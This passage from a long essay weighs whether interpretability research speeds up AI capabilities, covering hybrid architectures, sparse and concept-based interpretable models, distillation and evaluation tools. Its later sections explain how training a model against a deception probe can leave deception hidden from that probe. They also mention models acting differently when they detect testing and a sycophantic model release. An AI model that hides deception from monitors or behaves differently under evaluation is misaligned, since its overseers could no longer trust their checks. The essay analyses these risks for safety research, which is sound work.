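Induction heads provided part of the motivation for Mamba and one of its tests, but much of the architecture came from other work. Its basic block adapts the one in H3. Gu and Dao note that the gates in classical recurrent networks are a case of the same selection mechanism, and they list designs from 2016 and 2017 among those most closely related to theirs. Earlier researchers had also tried limited forms of selection. The main obstacle was speed, which Gu and Dao overcame with an algorithm that keeps the large state in a graphics processor's fastest memory.

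### The descendants in 2025 and 2026

In 2023 few people in AI safety expected this to lead to much. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* concluded that an architecture of this type would probably not become the state of the art. Chan commented that researchers had credited interpretability with capability advances before, but that he knew of no real advance from it, especially none that had persisted with scaling.

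Hybrid models have since grown far larger than those in the original papers. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) presents a family of open models that consist mostly of Mamba-2 layers (a later version of Mamba) and mixture-of-experts layers, which send each token through only a few of many subnetworks. NVIDIA kept only a small number of attention layers because each one must store keys and values for all the text so far during generation, whereas a Mamba-2 layer stores a state of constant size.

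The smallest of these models has 31.6 billion parameters and builds on two older NVIDIA hybrids, according to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025). *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that by June 2026 the company had extended the design to 550 billion parameters, with 55 billion active for any one token. NVIDIA kept the hybrid design for the models in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). Other developers also build on these models. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes adapting the 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Super with Welsh and other British material.

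Alibaba's Qwen models use a related layer called Gated DeltaNet. In Qwen3.5, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), it makes up three quarters of the layers and full attention the rest, and *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) gives the same proportion for a newer model. *Unlocking Feature Learning in Gated Delta Networks at Scale* (2026) traces the layer to Mamba-2 and gives its update rule as

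Sₜ = αₜ Sₜ₋₁(I − βₜ kₜkₜᵀ) + βₜ vₜkₜᵀ

The matrix S stores values v under keys k. At each step, the layer scales down the whole memory by the factor α, partly erases what it had stored under the current key, and writes the new value there. A model can later retrieve the value by presenting the key, which is the ability that associative recall tasks test. Kimi Linear, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, uses a finer version in which different parts of the memory fade at different rates (*Linear Attention Architectures*, 2026). Large public models also use linear attention. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) examines 12 public models from four hybrid families, the largest with 397 billion parameters.

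The measured benefits are mainly in efficiency. In Qwen3.5, only a quarter of the layers store keys and values, so the stored keys and values take up about a quarter of the memory they would in an ordinary transformer. The Qwen3.8-Next team also reports that a Gated DeltaNet hybrid beat a full-attention baseline on eight of nine selected benchmarks, but cautions that this does not show which component caused each improvement.

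Other developers save memory by alternating full attention with sliding-window attention, which covers only recent tokens. This design is common in leading open models, including OpenAI's, according to *Short window attention enables long-term memorization* (2025). When the Qwen3.8-Next team compared its own hybrid with one of this kind, its hybrid did better on seven of the nine benchmarks. Outsiders cannot tell how many of the strongest closed models use recurrent layers, because the companies that make them do not publish their full architectures.

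The 2023 verdicts were therefore half right. H3 and Hyena did not displace the transformer, but it is no longer true that nothing of this kind survives scaling, since several major open model families now use recurrent layers that descend partly from H3. When someone in the 2023 discussion asked which kinds of built-in structure other than attention had lasted, the reply listed skip connections, better position encodings and layer normalisation. Today that list could reasonably include recurrent layers used alongside attention.

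It is much less clear how far this success depended on induction heads. Their most direct trace in Gated DeltaNet is perhaps a short convolution applied to the queries, keys and values, which makes the last few tokens available much as H3's shift layer did. The rule for correcting the memory dates to work by Widrow and Hoff in 1960, and recurrent networks have long used gates. Anyone running models on long texts for many users already had a strong financial reason to replace some attention layers, and Mehta's team had begun doing so before H3. Hybrids would very probably have arrived without the induction-head work. It may have brought them forward by helping designers see sooner what their layers could not do, but the published record gives no good way to estimate by how much.

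The episode also resembles the transfer that safety researchers worry about. Barez and colleagues list applying interpretability methods beyond transformers as an open problem, so a finding about how transformers work may have helped developers build models that existing methods fit less well.

### Early exit and the logit lens

A pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, introduced the logit lens in 2020. A transformer normally turns its activations into a prediction only after the last layer, when it multiplies them by an output matrix W and converts the result into probabilities. The logit lens does the same with the activations h after an earlier layer ℓ:

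prediction at layer ℓ = softmax(W hₗ)

This roughly shows what the model would predict if it stopped there. In GPT-2, many predictions settled well before the last layer.

If a prediction has already settled, the remaining layers waste computation. *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (Schuster, Fisch and colleagues, 2022) introduced a system that lets a model stop early on easy tokens. The system estimates confidence after each layer, for example from the gap in probability between the two most probable tokens, and outputs a token once confidence passes a threshold. The researchers' main contribution was a statistical method for setting the threshold so that the output stays close to the full model's. They reported generation up to three times as fast.

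Early exit is older than the logit lens, however. In *Depth-Adaptive Transformer* (2019), Elbayad and colleagues had already trained translation models to make predictions from intermediate layers. The logit lens helps explain why this works, but engineers came up with the idea without it. It is also uncertain how widely the largest models use early exit. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* describes another way to speed up generation, in which small additional components draft the next few tokens and the full model checks them.

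### Attention sinks and gated attention

An attention head's weights across tokens must add up to one, so the head has to put its attention somewhere even when no token is relevant. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, found that models put much of this attention on the first few tokens, even when those tokens mean little. This explained why a model's predictions collapsed if a program discarded the oldest tokens to save memory. The team kept the first four tokens along with the most recent ones, which let existing models run stably on streams of up to four million tokens, although the models still could not use the discarded tokens in between.

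OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, released in 2025, include a learned extra term in the sum that normalises each head's attention weights, so a head can in effect attend to nothing. OpenAI compares this to attention sinks in the model card.

In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) on the Qwen team made a different change, multiplying each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1 that depends on the current token. They compared about 30 variants in models with up to 15 billion parameters, trained on up to 3.5 trillion tokens. The best variant consistently improved performance and reduced the average share of attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. Alibaba then used the gate in Qwen3-Next.

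The gate clearly remained useful at scale, but it is a weaker example of interpretability's influence than H3. Gates have been a standard part of neural networks for decades, and Qiu's team found a good position for one by trying many. The research on sinks mainly helped them explain why it worked. The original study of sinks also came from people who wanted to make language models cheaper to run, so greater secrecy among safety researchers would not have prevented it.

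### Why scaling laws are a doubtful example

Scaling laws have had a larger effect on capabilities than anything else that Bereska and Gavves list. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) fitted the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is a model's prediction error, N is its number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and the other symbols are constants. They concluded that developers had been training models that were too large for their data. To test this, they trained a model called Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters, which outperformed one four times its size that had used about the same amount of computation.

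This hardly counts as interpretability in the sense that matters here, because someone who knows a model's size, training data and test error has every quantity in the formula without looking at a single activation. Olsson and colleagues likewise separate the microscopic domain of interpretability from the macroscopic domain of scaling laws, and hope that sudden changes during training will connect the two.

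A broader definition of interpretability, one that includes scaling laws, is defensible. Barez and colleagues devote a chapter of their survey to how models change during training, and a scaling law is a kind of understanding. But a definition that includes any regularity in how models learn would cover much of machine learning. Without scaling laws, the list contains one well-documented influence on architecture and one doubtful gain in speed.

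### What the record shows about the first premise

The paper on induction heads satisfies the first premise because it helped developers build stronger models. Fu and colleagues used its ideas to diagnose a fault and designed a layer to fix it, which improved text prediction. The citations are also unlikely to have been merely polite, given what Hobbhahn and Chan learned from researchers who wrote two capability papers.

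A single clear case does not show how often interpretability findings influence architectures. People remember induction heads because somebody used them, and an estimate would also have to count the interpretability papers that had no such influence. The case also does not support the idea that safety and capability benefits rise in proportion, since nobody has pointed to a safety gain from induction heads comparable to their influence on architecture.

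Citations can easily exaggerate influence. Researchers need to explain why a new architecture works, and an interpretability finding may give them a good explanation for a design they reached by trial and error. They may also cite a well-known paper for a test that was available elsewhere, as associative recall was. A design change that follows from a test result is a stronger sign of influence. The H3 paper documents such a change, but the gated-attention paper does not.

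Interpretability findings can also influence architectures without being cited. Someone who describes a new hybrid will cite Mamba-2 and has no need to mention induction heads, so the link to the earlier finding is lost after a few steps. Undisclosed use inside companies does not appear in the public record, and a designer who uses a result only to reject a bad idea has nothing to publish. It is therefore impossible to say whether the public record overstates or understates the total effect.

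One commenter in the 2023 discussion observed that the capability papers that built on interpretability all seemed to rely on Anthropic's exploratory work on transformers in general, while a promising alignment technique had come from a narrower study of models' values. This fits Hobbhahn and Chan's view that foundational insights carry the most risk. Induction heads were also useful to designers because the finding came with a simple task that any good replacement for attention should solve. A small team could test a new layer on that task with a two-layer model before paying for a large training run.

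## Copying an interpretable design without its transparency

The designers of H3 used a finding about existing transformers, so they had no transparency to remove. Publishing an interpretable design is a harder case, because a developer may try to copy the parts that improve performance and leave out the parts that make the model understandable. Whether a developer can do this depends on the design.

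Many interpretable designs, such as weight-sparse training and the concept bottleneck, add a constraint to an ordinary model. A concept bottleneck makes the model express its internal state as a combination of concepts before it produces an output. Three of the five families of interpretable design that Barez and colleagues survey impose sparsity on features, weights or attention. A developer who removes the constraint usually gets the ordinary model back, and so gains nothing unless the researchers also invented something useful.

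Other designs replace a component of an ordinary network. In a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, each connection applies its own learned curve to its input instead of multiplying it by a weight. People can plot the curves of a small network and see what it computes. If such a component also performed better, a developer could use it in a network too large for anyone to understand this way.

The most ambitious designs split a system into parts that people can understand one at a time. Examples are cognitive emulation, which the AI company Conjecture proposed in 2023, and the standalone world-models that Thane Ruthenis proposed in 2025. Someone copying such a design might take one powerful part and connect it to something opaque.

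### Separable and inseparable gains

A design is separable to the extent that its performance gain survives when a developer removes whatever makes the model understandable. Suppose that an ordinary model needs one unit of training compute to reach some level of performance. A new component multiplies that amount by g, and an interpretability constraint multiplies it by c. If the two effects are independent, then

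cost of the published model = g × c

cost of an opaque copy = g

In a hypothetical example, the component cuts compute to 0.8 times the baseline, and the constraint then triples that. The published model needs 2.4 times as much compute as an ordinary one, so it looks uncompetitive. A developer who keeps the component but drops the constraint needs 20% less compute than the ordinary model.

In the opposite case, the component helps only under the constraint, perhaps because it repairs some of the damage that the constraint does. It still lowers the cost of a constrained model from 3 to 2.4, but it does nothing for an ordinary model, which has no such damage.

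| Model | Cost if the gain is separable | Cost if it is inseparable |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Constraint only | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Constraint and component (published) | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Component only (opaque copy) | 0.8 | 1.0 |

The two designs differ only in the last row. One can express the difference as a ratio:

separability = saving without the constraint / saving under the constraint

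The component saves 20% under the constraint in both designs, from 3 to 2.4. Without the constraint, it still saves 20% in the separable design, so the ratio is 1, but it saves nothing in the other design, so the ratio is 0. If it saved 10% without the constraint, from 1 to 0.9, the ratio would be 0.5.

This is why readers learn more from ablation tables than from headline scores. In an ablation, researchers remove or change one part of a design and retrain the model to see what difference it made. A headline score covers only the published model, and it is 2.4 in both cases. Even a paper with many ablations may not include one that removes the interpretability constraint, because researchers who care about the interpretable model tend to keep the constraint while they vary everything else.

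A cautious author could leave that row out, but this would give little protection, because any laboratory that suspects a component is useful can try it in a small ordinary model.

### OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers much like GPT-2, but after every training step they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights kept over the first half of training, and in their sparsest models about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They also allowed only about a quarter of the activations at each point to be nonzero. With so few connections, a neuron can read from and write to only a few places, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept across many neurons.

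To measure interpretability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple Python tasks, each with two possible continuations. One was to decide whether quoted text should end with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it with everything else in the model frozen at its average value. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models (models with nearly all weights nonzero) that predicted text equally well.

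The circuit for quotation marks has only 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron becomes active at any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal forward, so that the model can add the matching closing mark. The researchers chose three circuits that seemed simple and worked them out by hand, spending about a day on each. The result is convincing for such tasks but is weak evidence about complicated behaviour.

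These sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute, in both training and use, as dense models of similar capability. This is partly because their nonzero weights are scattered through each matrix, while the fastest circuits on AI chips work on solid blocks of numbers. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second on these matrix units, but only about 60 trillion on its other circuits. Gao and colleagues think sparse models of this kind can never match the efficiency of dense ones and are unlikely to reach frontier capabilities. They also found it difficult to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability.

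A copier would find little to keep. Many of the techniques in the ablations solve problems that sparsity creates:

- The researchers added a table that records how often each token follows each other token. It improved predictions because the few remaining weights no longer had to memorise these frequencies. A dense model has plenty of weights for this, so the benefit would probably disappear.
- They raised the learning rate as the number of nonzero weights fell, a rule that has no use in a model whose number of weights stays the same.
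- They removed the usual information about word positions, which made almost no difference to the loss.
- They used very small attention heads, which seemed to give each head a clearer meaning but made the model less efficient to run.

The researchers ran these tests on sparse models, so the results do not directly show what each technique would do in a dense one. The part most easily reused elsewhere may be a faster way to find the largest values in a list, which could help with any model that keeps only its strongest activations. In the terms of the example, c is at least 100 and the separable gain is close to zero. A developer who drops the constraint would have a model very similar to a 2019 transformer.

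Understanding gained from an interpretable model can carry over to opaque ones. Gao and colleagues found that one of their models judged how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the whole text. They predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close the list wrongly. It did, and the same method caused errors in dense models of similar capability. As with induction heads, the finding applied to models that lacked the design that revealed it.

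OpenAI released the weights and circuits of all the sparse models in the paper's experiments, along with code for visualising the circuits. Other researchers have since used the models for more interpretability work. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) studied one of OpenAI's coding models and a newer pair of models, one sparse and one dense, trained on simple stories. It tested whether single weights have meanings that people can state, and found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models do, which was not true of dense models.

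### Steerling-8B

In February 2026, the company Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a much larger interpretable model. It has about eight billion parameters, which is closer to the size of models people actually use, and was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. The announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), described it as the first interpretable model that could trace any token it generates to its input, to concepts people can understand and to its training data.

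*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling, a diffusion language model that learns to fill in masked tokens. It generates text in blocks of 64 tokens and can fill the positions within a block in any order. Guide Labs chose this approach partly because the model learns to represent missing information with a mask. One can then estimate how much an input word mattered by comparing the model's response to the word with its response to a mask in its place.

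Between the last layer and the output, the designers inserted a concept module. It rewrites the model's internal state as

h = k + u + r

where k is a weighted sum of concepts with human labels, u is a weighted sum of concepts that the model found for itself, and r is whatever remains. The score of a possible output token y is then

score(y) = k·W_y + u·W_y + r·W_y

where W_y is the list of output weights for that token. Because the score is a simple sum, anyone with access to the model can calculate exactly how much each concept contributed to it. Guide Labs built a library of more than 33,000 labelled concepts and trained a separate model to tag the training text with them. Steerling also has three times as many unlabelled concepts. In the finished model, any one token draws on at most 32 labelled and 128 unlabelled ones.

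#### How much the concepts explain

By Madsen and colleagues' measure, the concept module accounts for about 88% of the total size of these contributions, and r accounts for the rest. The 88% includes the unlabelled concepts, so it does not mean that a person can name the reasons for that share of what the model writes. An AI judge compared a random sample of the labelled concepts with the tokens that each most strongly promotes, and rated the matches 3.77 out of 5 on average. Tracing an output to training data means searching for similar passages, and the paper acknowledges that this does not establish that those passages caused the output.

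A forum post also titled *Steerling-8B* made the more basic criticism that training the model's activations to match labels could make the model look interpretable even if the concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. The concepts must have some effect, because the output layer receives only the sum above. But a concept's activation may also come to encode information beyond its label, a problem known as concept leakage, which Madsen and colleagues discuss.

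They also tested whether strengthening a concept changes what the model writes. On a scale from 0 to 2, the presence of a target concept averaged 0.03 without intervention and 1.25 when they strengthened the concept in the mid-trained model. But the text lost some quality, and on a combined score for concept and quality, strengthening the concept did no better than asking for it in a prompt to an earlier version of the model. Another limitation is that the module explains only the last step. The layers below it, which determine which concepts become active, are still an ordinary large neural network.

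#### What the transparency costs

Steerling averages 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size, trained with two to 16 times as much compute, average 57.8%, with individual averages ranging from 48.2% to 67.3%. The gap is wider after instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests. On a different set of benchmarks, the tuned Steerling averages 33.6%, while five comparable models average 45.4%. All of these models are well behind the current frontier.

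Such comparisons cannot isolate the penalty from adding the concept module, because the models also differ in data, compute and basic type. Madsen and colleagues therefore trained smaller models of both the diffusion and the ordinary left-to-right type, each with and without the module, over a thousandfold range of compute. They found a small penalty that stayed fixed as scale increased. The module's share of the parameters also falls with scale, from about 89% in a ten-million-parameter model to 4% at Steerling's size.

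This is good evidence against the idea that interpretability must reduce performance more as models grow, though there was no otherwise identical full-size model without the module for comparison. The smallest models with the module do unusually badly because the concept library is too large for them. This probably makes the fitted curves exaggerate how steeply performance improves with size.

In an ablation on smaller models, the researchers removed the leftover term r to force the whole prediction through concepts. Capability fell enough that they decided to keep r. So the design loses little capability partly because some of the prediction still passes through r, which nobody can interpret.

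#### What a copier could take

Steerling contains a clear example of a separable component: Causal Diffusion, Guide Labs' version of an earlier method called block diffusion. Both methods generate text one block at a time, but block diffusion processes both a masked and a clean copy of every text during training. Causal Diffusion drops the clean copy, which roughly halves the compute needed for training. The paper includes models that use Causal Diffusion without the concept module, the kind of comparison missing from the sparse-transformer paper.

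Compared with block diffusion, g is therefore about 0.5. If the extra parameters are a rough guide to the extra compute, c is about 1.04 at Steerling's size, before counting any loss in quality. The published design would then need about 0.52 times as much compute as block diffusion, and an opaque copy about 0.50 times as much. The gain is almost entirely separable from the transparency, but a copier would save little compute by dropping the transparency. Skipping the data preparation might save more work, since Guide Labs had to tag about 11 billion passages of text with concepts.

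The gain is also less important than a halving suggests, because it matters only to developers who want to train diffusion models of this type. The paper does not show that Causal Diffusion beats ordinary left-to-right training, and the two kinds of model use different loss measures, which makes a direct comparison unreliable. Other researchers had already shown that a conventionally trained diffusion model could generate text block by block with little loss of quality, so someone else might well have taken the next step soon.

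The paper's account of Guide Labs' mistakes may be more useful to a competitor. Guide Labs had gradually increased the share of masked tokens during training because this seemed to work slightly better in small tests. In the full run, the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, peaked around the middle and then fell by about a quarter. In a short follow-up run, spreading the masking evenly over light and heavy levels raised the score from 29.8% to 41.6%, while continued heavy masking left it at 28.0%. This lesson does not depend on concepts, so anyone training an opaque diffusion model can use it to avoid the same mistake. The tagging system might also help an ordinary developer choose training data, though the paper does not test this.

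In June 2026 Guide Labs began offering the instruction-tuned version through Clarity, a platform that Plant and Guo (2026) describe in *Introducing Clarity* as an invitation-only research preview. The invitation requirement limits who can use the newer model, but anyone can read about the design in the paper.

Neither the OpenAI paper nor the Guide Labs paper reports a case of a developer copying part of its design into an opaque model. But both designs are recent, and private use could again go unnoticed.

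### Systems built from understandable parts

Conjecture's cognitive emulation proposal was to build systems that reason roughly as people do, in steps that people can follow, and that rely as little as possible on processes nobody understands, so that their builders could predict their limits. Ruthenis proposed standalone world-models, in which an algorithm would compress a large body of data into a model of the world made of concepts that people could inspect. Human operators would then combine those concepts to answer questions or find new inventions, without building an agent that pursues its own goals.

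Neither proposal comes with scores or ablations, so any judgement about separability has to rest on how the parts fit together. The world-model proposal looks quite separable. It needs a learning algorithm that predicts the world better than current systems, and a commenter warned that someone could combine such an algorithm with reinforcement learning, which trains a system to act in pursuit of rewards. The commenter pointed out that this had happened to transformers soon after they succeeded at modelling language. Ruthenis agreed that sufficiently powerful compression algorithms could serve either purpose.

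However, the algorithm might work only because it has to produce well-organised concepts. A person can imagine a triangular light bulb without having stored the idea, by combining two concepts they already have, and Ruthenis expects a good world-model to work in the same way. If the model is powerful because it reuses concepts in this way, someone copying the design would lose that power by giving up the organised concepts. But they could keep the concepts and add an opaque planner, so that the system as a whole would be unreadable even though its world-model was still readable.

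A developer can also lose transparency gradually, without deciding to remove it. Suppose people understand each part of a system but still need to check how every pair of parts interacts. Ten parts make 45 pairs, and a thousand make 499,500. Many pairs will not interact, but larger groups may behave in ways that checking pairs would not reveal. A developer who keeps adding parts because each one improves performance may end up with a system that nobody understands as a whole, even though every part came with an explanation.

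The sparse transformers already show a mild version of this. The circuit for quotation marks uses nine of the 41 connections between its four main components and the rest of the network. Six channels in the bracket-counting circuit have 283 connections, and parts that the researchers left out of their explanation add another 1,217. Gao and colleagues expect complex behaviour in more capable models to require extremely large circuits, even on optimistic assumptions, and people might need automated tools to understand them.

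One participant in the 2023 discussion about publishing thought this kind of loss was normal. Researchers gain some understanding of their networks, which helps someone design a better architecture or train a larger model, and the result is a more complicated network that they understand less well. A developer could prevent this by not enlarging a system faster than people can check it, but a competitor who has read the same papers need not follow that rule.

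### Distillation

A developer may not need the design at all. Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. In a common version, the student learns by reducing

loss = Σ p(y) log[p(y)/q(y)]

where p(y) is the probability that the teacher gives to a token y, q(y) is the student's probability for the same token, and the sum covers every possible token. The loss is zero when the two models make identical predictions. Nothing in the formula refers to the teacher's weights or concepts, so the student can be an ordinary opaque network.

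Inseparability therefore does not prevent copying by distillation. In the earlier example, a component that works only under a constraint is useless in an opaque model. But once the publisher has used 2.4 units to train the interpretable model, a copier can train a student model on its outputs without knowing how any component works. Copying is still possible when interpretability requires many more resources, because the publisher supplies most of them.

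Distilling an interpretable model is attractive only if it is a better teacher than the other models available, and neither design is. OpenAI's sparse models complete short pieces of Python, which a dense model can do equally well with at most a hundredth of the compute. Steerling performs worse than many open models that anyone could distil instead. So far, knowledge has passed from conventional models to interpretable ones, since the sparse models were trained on text generated by versions of GPT-4.

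Similar methods can also add transparency to an opaque model. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with small connecting networks called bridges that translate the activations of one into those of the other. They trained the sparse model so that the pair still predicted text well when a computation began in one model and finished in the other. They then altered a channel in the sparse model that recorded the type of quotation mark, and used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close double-quoted text with a single quotation mark. The models were tiny and the behaviour was simple, but the experiment shows that researchers may be able to study an opaque model through an interpretable partner.

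Distillation would become a serious concern if an interpretable design outperformed the alternatives. A successful standalone world-model, for example, would be an excellent teacher model. Anyone with its weights could generate as much training data as they could afford, with exact probabilities. Invitation-only access, such as Guide Labs uses for Clarity, would slow this down, but a customer could still collect the outputs.

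### Whether costly methods are safe to publish

Stephen Casper argued that interpretable methods are most worth publishing when they greatly reduce a model's performance. A developer who wants the strongest possible model has little use for such methods. Few companies will develop them on their own, so publishing them may bring a safety benefit that would otherwise arrive much later or never.

Weight-sparse transformers fit this argument very well. They are too expensive for commercial use, and copying the design without its transparency seems to offer negligible benefit. Meanwhile, other researchers have already used the released models to learn more about individual weights. Publication also lets outsiders try to make these models cheaper. Gao and colleagues list several unsolved engineering problems, such as neurons that stop responding during training and chips that handle scattered weights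 badly. Some solutions might also help opaque sparse models, but sparse training is currently so inefficient that this is a distant worry.

Casper's argument is weaker when a design includes a component that would also improve ordinary models. In the invented example, a cautious reader would see that the model costs 2.4 times as much as its rivals and conclude that publication was harmless, even though one of its components would cut everyone else's costs by 20%. A high total cost is evidence that the constraint is expensive, but very little evidence about the component. Before relying on the argument, researchers should at least test each new component in an ordinary model, which they can usually do at small scale.

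Designs that give up performance for interpretability also seem less harmless when that loss might shrink or when one part could be valuable alone. A sceptic of the world-model proposal guessed, with what he called huge uncertainty, that demanding so much interpretability would set a system back by about four generations of GPT models. An interpretable world-model built with the technology of a future GPT-10 would then be about as useful as GPT-6. No competitor would want to copy a finished system that far behind, but they might still want the learning algorithm used to build it, which Casper's argument does not cover.

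### What the designers withhold

OpenAI and Guide Labs published their methods in considerable detail, as one would expect when the designs offer little or nothing useful to copy. Researchers with more ambitious agendas have been more guarded. When Conjecture announced cognitive emulation, it said it would share few technical details for now because other developers were racing to build the most powerful systems possible.

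Ruthenis published the general case for standalone world-models but said that concrete sketches of the compression algorithms should not be made public. He would share them only with people who understood the risks, could keep quiet and would be useful contributors. When the commenter who had raised the danger objected that AI researchers were notoriously bad at keeping secrets, Ruthenis answered that groups manage to keep commercial secrets and that this was a similar task with higher stakes.

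Withholding the algorithm makes the agenda much harder to assess. A researcher in program induction, the automatic discovery of programs that explain data, asked what Ruthenis had that specialists in that field lacked. Ruthenis decided that it might be unwise to answer publicly and offered to do so privately. He also asked the researcher to post an impression of the answer afterwards, so that other readers would at least learn whether an informed outsider had found it convincing.

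## What developers can do with published evaluation tools

Ruthenis keeps his algorithms private, but researchers who build evaluation tools usually publish them in full, because a measurement is of little use if others can't repeat it. Most of these tools work on ordinary opaque models, so a developer can adopt one without changing a model's architecture. The risk therefore depends mainly on what the developer does with the measurements.

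### How the main tools work

Anyone who can send questions to a model can run a benchmark on it, because scoring requires only the answers.

A probe requires access to the model's activations. In the simplest case it computes

p = σ(w·h + b)

where h holds the activations, w and b are learned numbers, and p is the estimated probability that some property is present, for instance that a statement is false. Researchers find w and b by training on labelled examples. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information. It doesn't show that the model uses that information, and Barez and colleagues warn researchers to be careful about what they conclude from its presence.

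A sparse autoencoder finds patterns, called features, which researchers label only afterwards. It can therefore find something nobody was looking for, though the labels may be wrong.

A circuit tracer follows a computation through several layers. It typically replaces parts of the model with more readable approximations and draws a graph of which features influenced which between prompt and answer. Researchers can then change a feature and see whether the answer changes. *Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding* (2025) argues that such causal evidence can expose deceptive reasoning that behavioural methods may overlook.

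### Diagnosis, training and final checks

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey et al., 2025) lists real-time monitoring for unsafe reasoning as an application of the field, alongside improving how models are trained and how finished models are run. A developer who downloads a tool can use it to diagnose a weakness, train a model directly on the tool's output, or check a model after training.

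In diagnosis, the developer uses the tool to help locate a fault, then fixes it by other means, such as better data. This often raises capability, because many of the faults a tool can find also make a model worse at its job. One of Potts's examples is the discovery of register tokens (spare positions where a model can store intermediate results), which led to better image models. In spring 2026, Goodfire published a probe-based method for finding the training data behind unwanted behaviour, and another for predicting what a model will learn from a dataset before training starts.

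Whether diagnosis also improves safety depends on the fault. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* reports that OpenAI's expert testers felt something was off before the release of the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, and suggests that good internal debugging tools might have helped them turn this impression into a specific finding. This is a plausible guess rather than a result, and Goodfire sells such tools.

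When a developer trains a model on a tool's output, the model learns, in part, to score well on that tool. The effect on capability or safety depends on what the tool measures, and the training may make the tool's scores useless as evidence.

A final check before release doesn't make a model more capable, but it improves safety if a bad result leads someone to delay or change the release. Tools that examine a model's internals are attractive for this check because behaviour during a test can be misleading. *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety*, a May 2026 study by Aranguri and Bloom at Goodfire, covers models whose output states that they are being tested.

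| Use | Capability | Safety | Tool's value as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing and fixing a fault | Often rises | Improves if the fault was dangerous | Mostly survives, but falls with repeated use |
| Training on the tool's output | Rises if the property is useful to customers | Improves if the model learns the intended behaviour | Falls, and may disappear |
| Checking a finished model | No direct effect | Improves if the result affects decisions | Survives |

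If a developer keeps changing the data until the probe stops flagging problems, diagnosis becomes a slow form of training. It still applies much less selection pressure than reinforcement learning does. Picking the best of eight versions of a model by probe score applies at most three bits of selection (log₂ 8 = 3), while reinforcement learning applies such selection repeatedly, over many thousands of responses.

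### Why training on a detector weakens it

Developers keep a held-out measure out of training so that its result remains evidence about the model. The argument for treating interpretability tools this way has five steps:

1. A developer has a probe that catches most of a model's deception, but not all of it.
2. The developer penalises the model whenever the probe raises an alarm.
3. Training reinforces anything that avoids the penalty. Honest answers avoid it, and so do deceptive answers that the probe misses.
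4. The penalty is the same for both, namely zero, so it gives the model no reason to prefer honesty to hidden deception.
5. After training the probe is quiet in either case, and the developer cannot tell from it which one happened.

The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." In 2025 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called training on interpretability techniques "the Most Forbidden Technique". Steven Byrnes quotes both in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) and agrees with them about straightforward versions of the practice in language models. Experiments have shown that a model can sometimes learn to keep an unwanted behaviour while evading the detector that used to catch it.

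An example with invented numbers shows how much information the developer loses. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are deceptive. The probe catches 80 of these and misses 20. Training then removes 75 of the 80 that the probe caught. The developer also has a second tool, never used in training, that catches 60% of deceptive answers, both among those the probe catches and among those it misses.

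| | Deceptive and visible to the probe | Deceptive and hidden | All deceptive answers | Share the probe catches | Alarms from the second tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80 | 20 | 100 | 80% | 60 |
| After, if all 75 became honest | 5 | 20 | 25 | 20% | 15 |
| After, if 60 became honest and 15 hidden | 5 | 35 | 40 | 12.5% | 24 |
| After, if all 75 became hidden | 5 | 95 | 100 | 5% | 60 |

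The probe raises five alarms after training in every case. Someone who still believed it caught 80% of deceptive answers would estimate that about six remained, when the true number might be 25 or 100. Only the second tool can distinguish these cases.

The probe gets much worse even in the best case, where the model learned no evasion. Training removed the deception that the probe could detect, so most of what remains is deception it was already missing. A developer may reasonably accept this, since the model now deceives a quarter as often. But the developer can no longer use the probe as the final check and needs another one.

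### Goodfire's experiment with probes as rewards

Checking a long answer for false statements is slow and expensive because it means looking up every claim. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire tried to replace most of this checking with probes. They used Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters.

The training data for the probes began with about 20,000 questions that call for long answers, in fields such as biology, law and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model than Gemma, picked out the factual claims in Gemma's answers and checked them by web search. Its judgments served as the training labels.

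Two of the probes monitor Gemma's text. One marks where each factual claim begins and ends, and the other estimates the probability that the claim is false. When the estimate is high, the system asks Gemma in a separate context to maintain, retract or correct the claim. Two more probes score the reply, one for retractions and one for corrections. The reward for reinforcement learning is

reward = legibility × relevance × probe score

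where the original Gemma judges the first two by reading the reply.

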